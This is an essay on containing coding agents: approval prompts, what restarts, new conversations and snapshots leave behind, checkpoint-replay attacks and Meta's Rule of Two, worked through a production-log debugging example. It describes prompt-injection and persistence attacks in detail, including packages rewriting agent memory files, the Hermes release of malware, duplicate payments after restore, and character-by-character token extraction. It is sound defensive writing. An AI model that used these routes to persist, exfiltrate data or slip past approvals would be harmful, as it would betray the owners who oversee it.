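The prompt also has to reach the user intact. If the sandboxed program could write to the same terminal, it might print a harmless file name over the real one. In Wang's demonstration, the supervisor denies the program direct access to the terminal. All the program's output goes through the supervisor, which passes none of it on while a prompt is waiting. The supervisor also discards anything typed before the prompt appears, so a keystroke meant for the program cannot count as an answer. Wang describes the result as a proof of concept that is not ready for production use.

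An approval should cover only what the user was asked to approve. Wang's demonstration lets the user reply "always" but stores only the path, so a user who answers "always" to a request to read a file also approves later requests to write to it. For refusals, Salerno and colleagues recommend letting the user reject either one action or the whole approach behind it.

Finally, a prompt can show related requests together. Parkinson and colleagues observe that approval systems rarely account for what access an agent already has or how often it has asked for more. In their simulated attack, a single prompt listing all eight private repositories and the agent's request to publish a code change would have made the pattern obvious. Their design sends the owner one combined request when the agent's budget runs out.

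Combining requests is sensible, but there is little evidence that it helps. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirmations at intermediate points in a task to a single one at the end, but this does not show that they judged the requests more accurately. People can also miss a single harmful item in a long list. Protected prompts and trusted descriptions remove known ways of misleading the user, but none of these studies measured how many more harmful requests people refuse as a result.

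### Judging a request between runs

With fixed grants, the developer reviews a request for the log only after the run has ended. She would probably judge it better then than in the middle of other work, but none of the studies above compares the two directly, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

Some of the evidence favours a single review per run. The paid testers refused dangerous commands more often at the start of a session than after 50 prompts, so a person who sees one request per run should be less tired. But even early in a session, they refused only about 17 percent of dangerous commands. Users' greater willingness to reject plans also suggests that they think more about larger decisions, though not necessarily about security.

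Other evidence suggests that people can be just as inattentive when they decide in advance. Most of the Android users in Felt and colleagues' study paid no attention to the list of permissions, which they saw before installing the app. In Yan's experiment, every action that read private data was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without hindering the task, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. However, those participants were setting a general rule without a particular request in front of them, whereas the developer would know which log the agent wanted and why the last run had failed.

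Reviewing outside the run does not prevent habituation either. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed people who review agents' code changes to open-source projects. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate for these changes rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent and they wrote less in their comments, while approval of changes by human programmers fell over the same period. Yu and colleagues consider habituation under a growing workload the most likely explanation. They did not establish that the additional approvals were mistakes, so the agents' code may have been good enough to approve.

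A direct test would give developers the same requests, some harmful, and randomly assign each request to either a prompt during a run or a review before a restart. Researchers would compare error rates and time spent. They would also need to vary how often developers restart, because developers who review a new list of grants every ten minutes may soon approve it as automatically as they would a prompt.

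## When a fresh sandbox is safer than a changed one

A developer who judges a request between runs also decides what the next run inherits from the last one. If she lets compromised files, notes or credentials into a fresh sandbox, it is no longer clean.

Suppose the debugging agent has installed packages, run the tests and reported that it needs the production log. To replace its sandbox, the developer or her software takes six steps:

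1. Stop the run. The agent's software stops calling the model and carrying out its commands. It saves a record of what the agent did outside the sandbox, such as messages sent or packages published.
2. End every process in the sandbox, including background programs. A program that kept running could change a file after the developer had inspected it.
3. Cancel the run's credentials with the services that issued them, since deleting the sandbox does not invalidate them.
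4. Select and inspect the work to keep. The developer exports the code changes as a patch, a text file that lists the changed lines, and reads it.
5. Review the new grants against the task. The next run gets only the access that its own stage needs.
6. Start a new sandbox from a known image, with an empty context. The developer applies the patch to a clean copy of the repository and gives the agent a task description that she has written or checked.

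Choosing which work to carry over takes the most judgement. If the developer copied the whole project directory, she might also copy Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change to the project's history. A patch normally leaves out the hooks, but it can still change a build script or a file of instructions for agents, so she should read those changes first.

### What survives other kinds of restart

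People who want a clean start also restart a process, open a new conversation or restore a snapshot, but each of these clears less than replacing the sandbox does.

| Method | What it clears | What can survive inside or near the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting a process | That process's memory, open files and connections | The model's context, files, other processes |
| Opening a new conversation | The model's current context | Files, running processes, saved memory, existing grants |
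| Restoring a snapshot | Later changes to whatever the snapshot covers | Anything harmful that the snapshot already contained, and everything it does not cover |
| Starting a fresh sandbox | Old processes, old context and files left behind | Work the owner carries over, shared caches, memory stored elsewhere |

None of these methods reverses the agent's effects on outside services or cancels its tokens.

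Opening a new conversation keeps the same sandbox, but it is the easiest step to mistake for replacing the sandbox because the model appears to start without any earlier context. If a malicious package has replaced the test program, the agent will still run the malicious version in the new conversation.

The new context may also contain information from earlier sessions. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of coding agents' source code, found five agents, including SWE-agent and OpenHands, that keep no memory between sessions. Among the others, Cline and Gemini CLI save rules they have learned, Codex extracts memories from past sessions, and OpenCode stores whole sessions, including every message and tool output, so that users can resume them.

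An attacker's text can survive in this memory. *MemHarmBench* (2026) describes how an agent may save an instruction from a web page as a rule or preference, then follow it in a later session after the page is gone. *Bad Memory* (2026) notes that coding agents can edit files such as `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md`, which they load at the start of a session. It describes an exploit in which a malicious package for npm, the JavaScript package manager, changed an agent's global memory files and a command that ran whenever the user submitted a prompt. The attack persisted across projects, sessions and reboots.

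The debugging agent could install such a package in its first step. If the sandbox can write to the agent's memory files in the user's home directory, deleting the sandbox will not remove the attack, and reverting the repository may not help either. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, notes that coding agents work on files under version control, but that their memory does not use it.

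Summaries and caches can also carry an attack into a new sandbox. Some agent software replaces a long context with a model-written summary, and a misled model can copy an attacker's instruction into it. A package cache shared by several sandboxes can deliver the same malicious package to each of them. The owner can avoid both problems by writing the new task description herself and giving the new sandbox a cache that the old one could not change.

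### What a snapshot restores

A snapshot, or checkpoint, is a saved copy of an agent's state from partway through a run. The image for a fresh sandbox exists before the run starts, so nothing the agent reads can affect it. A snapshot may include an attacker's instructions or a process the attacker controls, and restoring it brings them back.

Snapshots also differ in what they save. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, sorted 12 systems into three groups. Some, such as LangGraph, save the conversation and the agent's progress but not its files. Others, such as Cline, save the project files but not running programs. A few, such as E2B, save the whole sandbox, including its file system, memory and processes.

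Restoring a partial snapshot can combine states that never existed together. In one of Wu and colleagues' attacks, an agent called Hermes removes malware from a repository and runs a security check, which passes. The attacker's instructions then cause a failure, and the user restores the files from before the clean-up. The agent still has its record of the successful check, so it releases the repository with the malware in it, even though nobody has forged the check or tampered with the snapshot.

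Wu and colleagues ran 347 tasks on each of five systems and restored a randomly chosen checkpoint in each of the 1,735 runs. In 67.2 percent of runs, restoring left out some internal state that mattered to the rest of the task. E2B had none of these failures because it saves the whole sandbox. The researchers counted any state that could change the task's outcome as relevant to security, so these percentages are not rates of successful attacks. However, they built attacks for a sample of 30 failures, and all 30 worked.

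### Why restoring a snapshot does not undo outside actions

Even a snapshot of the entire sandbox excludes the bank, mail server or code-hosting site the agent has used. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker can exploit this. A user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a reference number and completes the transfer. It then asks for a receipt from a service Bob controls, which returns a malformed response and crashes the agent. The agent's software restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent pays Bob again.

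Banks can normally detect a repeated request by its reference number, because an ordinary program sends the same number when it retries. A language model writes the request again and may give it a different number, in which case the bank treats it as a new payment. In Zheng and colleagues' test with a simulated bank, all ten trials with a restored checkpoint produced a duplicate payment, while none of the ten trials without a restored checkpoint did.

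Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back a used permission. In a second attack, an employee gets a manager's approval to delete one customer's data, and the agent receives a token meant to work once. After the deletion, the employee restores the checkpoint from just after the approval and tells the agent to delete a different customer's data. A service that checked only the token's signature accepted the restored token in both attempts, while a service that kept a list of used tokens rejected every attempt.

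Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that guaranteed each outside action would happen exactly once. They propose ACRFence, which would record irreversible actions and check later requests against the record. If the agent repeated an action, ACRFence would return the saved response instead of performing the action again. If the agent changed something important, such as the recipient, ACRFence would block the request until someone explicitly started a new branch of the work. They have not built ACRFence, and the model that compares the requests could make mistakes. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) tests how five frameworks resume interrupted work and supplies a working repair for the component that saves checkpoints.

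Keeping a record is difficult because an agent can fail between acting and recording the action. Wu and colleagues tested this with 96 payments, messages and changes to resources. When the agent acted before recording the action, recovery went wrong in 90 cases. The risk with this order is that the agent makes a payment twice. When it recorded the action first, recovery went wrong in 93 cases, and the risk is that the payment is never made.

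A new agent in a fresh sandbox has no record of what the old one sent or published, so it may repeat those actions. Before starting the new agent, the developer should check the outside services' records and include any completed actions in the task description.

### Servers replaced on a schedule

Engineers have tried routine replacement on servers. Self-cleansing intrusion tolerance, a method from George Mason University, is designed on the assumption that some attacks will succeed, and it limits how long an intruder can stay. Several virtual servers share the work. At regular intervals, whether or not anyone has noticed an attack, a controller takes one offline and reloads it from a clean image while another takes its place.

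Verma, Huang and Sood (2007), in *Proactively Managing Security Risk*, built a model of this around exposure time, the period for which a server is exposed to the internet before its next cleaning. They began with a standard formula:

expected annual loss = asset value × exposure factor × attacks per year

The exposure factor is the share of the asset's value that a successful attack destroys. In the model, shortening the exposure time reduces this share along an S-shaped curve, because an intruder has less time to explore the server and do damage. Very short exposure times reduce the number of requests the servers can handle, and the owner also has to allow for the longest transaction and the time it takes to restore a server. The shape of the curve is an assumption, so the predicted savings are only as reliable as that assumption.

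In *SCIT Based Moving Target Defense Reduces and Shifts Attack Surface*, Nagarajan and Sood (2014) found that replacing a server took 44 seconds. If this interrupted an attacker who was guessing passwords, the attacker had to spend another 166 seconds repeating earlier work. They also counted features an attacker might use, such as running processes and open ports. A clean Apache web server had 1,537, which rose to 1,565 after four hours of use and 1,699 after 32 days. The count treats every feature as equally dangerous, so it is a weak measure of how much harder an attack becomes.

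In *New Intrusion Tolerance Technology Treats Attacks as Inevitable*, a 2008 Dark Reading news report, the security consultant Thomas Ptacek questioned whether replacing a server helps at all. He objected that the new server has the same vulnerability as the old one and that attacks take milliseconds. His objection applies even more strongly to agents, because a web page that has misled one agent can mislead a new one as soon as the new agent reads it.

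Agents are also harder to replace than servers. *Economics of Resilient Cloud Services* (2016) explains that an application on rotating servers usually has to keep its state in a separate system so that a new server can carry on. An agent's most useful state is its context, which a replacement discards. Dark Reading also reported that server rotation suited short transactions, such as web requests, but not file transfers. A debugging session is more like a file transfer than a web request.

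It makes sense to consider replacing a sandbox when its agent is about to gain access that a misled agent could abuse. Elapsed time is a poor guide because an agent can work safely for hours on trusted files or come under an attacker's control in its first minute online.

### What a replacement costs

The sandbox itself can start quickly. Wang and Zheng compare start-up times for Sandlock and several alternatives, including gVisor, which handles a program's system calls in a separate kernel that runs as an ordinary program.

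| Sandbox | Approximate start-up time | Do Wang and Zheng describe measuring it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | 6 ms | Yes |
| Firejail or bubblewrap | 30 ms | No |
| Firecracker | 100 ms | No |
| gVisor | 200 ms | No |
| Docker without root privileges | 300 ms | No |

Wang and Zheng measured Sandlock by running a trivial command 20 times and taking the median. They also measured Docker with root privileges, at roughly 260 milliseconds. They don't mention the other systems in their account of the experiments, so the figures for those systems are better treated as rough comparisons.

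Preparing the environment usually takes much longer than starting the sandbox. In *AOS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on changing workloads, environment set-up took a median of 201 seconds across 1,750 trials, and more than 366 seconds in a tenth of them. Setting up the agent took another 13 seconds. Even the slowest start-up time in the table is less than 0.2 percent of 201 seconds, so a faster sandbox would barely shorten such a restart. An image with the required packages already installed would help more.

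Set-up time matters most when tasks are short. The agents in AOS-Bench worked for a median of 40 minutes, but *AgentCgroup* (2026) measured tasks of 5 to 11 minutes and found that starting the container and the agent took 31 to 48 percent of the total time. An owner who replaced the sandbox several times during such a short task could spend more time on set-up than on the task.

The new agent also has to relearn what the old one knew. *Stratum* (Sehgal and Panahandeh, 2026) measured how much saved notes help, using eight real software bugs. A fresh agent with notes from an earlier session identified the file that caused the bug in 21 of 24 trials, compared with 6 of 24 for an agent that could only retrieve material from the repository. The agent with notes also had a median token cost 4.5 times lower (tokens are the units of text that model providers charge for).

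Notes can therefore recover much of the lost work, at least on this small sample. But the experiment did not test whether notes are safe, and an agent that has read an attacker's text may repeat it in its notes. The developer can reduce this risk by passing on only facts that are easy to check, such as the name of a failing test and the line where it fails. The new agent can confirm both by running the test.

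### The Rule of Two and its use of a new session

Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent to have at most two of three properties in a session: untrusted input, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change state or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent must either start a new session with a fresh context or work under supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Parkinson and colleagues based the ceiling in elastic least privilege on this rule.

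The two schemes differ on whether a session may exchange one property for another. Meta gives the example of an agent that browses the internet, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Parkinson and colleagues' issuer would refuse the internal access because it counts every property the session has ever had, including the outside channel.

Meta's version is reasonable if the owner can close the channel completely. A connection that closed before the agent read any private data cannot carry that data out. The text of untrusted input and private data, however, stays in the context after the permission ends. The stricter rule protects an owner who missed an open connection, but it blocks some safe sequences of work.

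A new session helps only if it stays free of at least one of the three properties, so Parkinson and colleagues do not regard a restart as enough on its own. If the developer gives a new agent the production log, the package server and bug reports from outsiders, the session soon has all three again. The owner has to change what the new agent receives, for example by giving it a checked finding instead of the log.

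An agent that satisfies the Rule of Two can still be unsafe in other ways. Meta says the rule does not cover ordinary mistakes or excessive privileges. An agent without access to private data can still delete files or publish faulty code.

### Deciding whether to replace the sandbox

The decision comes down to whether a replacement would prevent more expected harm than it costs. Let p be the probability that the running agent misuses the new access, and p′ the probability that a fresh agent does. If D is the damage from misuse and C is the cost of replacing the sandbox, replacement is worthwhile when

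(p − p′) × D > C

C includes set-up, repeated work and the developer's review time. Suppose replacement takes 20 minutes and reduces the probability of misuse from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. It is worthwhile if misuse would do damage equivalent to more than about 22 hours of work. *Markov Decision Process to Enforce Moving Target Defence Policies* (2019) applied a decision model to self-cleansing servers and similarly found that resetting was the best choice only when it imposed little burden or the possible damage was high.

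Replacing the sandbox achieves little if the fresh agent reads the same malicious text and gets the same access. In the formula, p′ is then almost equal to p, so the replacement is not worth the trouble even if the new sandbox starts in 6 milliseconds.

Nobody can estimate these probabilities accurately for a single request. But an owner can usually answer simpler questions about them, in this order:

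1. Does the change only remove access? If so, make it in the running sandbox and close any files and connections that the old access left open. If the reason for removing access is a suspected attack, end the run.
2. Can a supervisor perform the operation and return a result in a fixed format, with no private data or outside text? If so, the running agent can have the result without a new grant.
3. Would the new access give the session untrusted input, private data and an outside channel, counting everything it has already read? If so, do not grant it to the running session.
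4. Has the session read outsiders' text, run their code or otherwise given them a chance to alter the sandbox? If not, a lease in the running sandbox is reasonable.
5. If outsiders may have influenced the session, could the owner undo the worst likely misuse? If so, a lease may still be enough. If not, use a fresh sandbox.
6. Before any replacement, can the owner check the work that the new run needs? If she can't, or if the new run would need the same dangerous combination, she should perform the operation herself, approve each use or refuse it.

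A new conversation removes malicious text from the model's context, but it doesn't restore a test program that a malicious package has replaced in the sandbox. The replacement may also be able to use any access the owner adds to that sandbox.

Whether a sandbox is worth replacing depends on the risk of the new permission as well as on whether outsiders might have influenced the sandbox. Coding agents routinely run packages written by strangers, so an owner who replaced the sandbox whenever such influence was possible would rarely finish a task. Permission to edit another source directory is low risk if the project has a protected version history and someone reviews the changes before running them. Permission to read customer records is riskier because the owner cannot undo a disclosure.

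### The production log and three variants

In the production-log example, the agent has installed packages and run tests, and it can still reach the package server. It now asks to search the whole log because the developer does not know in advance which lines matter. The log would add private data to a session that already has the other two properties, so she should not grant access as things stand.

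The developer could cut the network completely and then grant access to the log, which the Rule of Two would permit. But a package's installation script may have left a background program in the sandbox. That program could copy customer data from the log into a source file, and a later run with network access could send the data out.

A fresh sandbox avoids this. It starts from an image the old run could not change, and it has read-only access to the log and a clean copy of the source code, but no network access. The agent in it finds the cause and reports a file name, a line number and one error type from a fixed list. The developer checks that the file and line exist and plausibly explain the crash.

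Instead of ending the first run, she may be able to pause it while the second agent reads the log. The first agent can then continue with the checked finding and keep everything it has learned about the code. An attacker who misled the second agent could make it name the wrong line, but could pass very little private data through such a short report.

Now suppose the developer only wants to remove network access once the packages are installed. This narrows the agent's permissions, so she can do it in the running sandbox. She also has to end any background programs from the installation and close existing connections at the proxy. Restarting would take time and add little protection. But if she is removing access because the agent tried to contact an unknown address, she should end the run, because the agent's files and context may already be compromised.

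In another variant, the agent needs a single fact from the log. A supervisor can find the latest crash and return the error type, file name and line number. The agent never opens the log, so the sandbox doesn't need to be replaced. The supervisor should leave out the error message, because these often quote what a user typed, which could be private data or an attacker's instruction. It should also run a fixed search. If the agent could choose the search terms, it could ask whether the log contains a token that starts with "a", then one that starts with "b", and work out the whole token one character at a time.

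The last variant is the most dangerous. The agent has read bug reports from the public and now asks for permission to publish its fix. If it has also read the production log, publishing would give it the third property. If it has seen no private data, the Rule of Two would allow the request, but a malicious change could still reach the project's users before anyone noticed. Deleting the change later would not undo its effects on people who had already installed it.

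She should keep publishing rights out of that session. She can export the patch, read it and test it in a fresh sandbox that has no access to the bug reports. A small program outside both sandboxes can then publish exactly the version she reviewed and tested, identified by a digest of its contents. This prevents the mistake in the Hermes attack, where the agent checked one version and released another. Starting a new agent with publishing rights and asking it to read the bug reports again would recreate the same risk, despite the restart.
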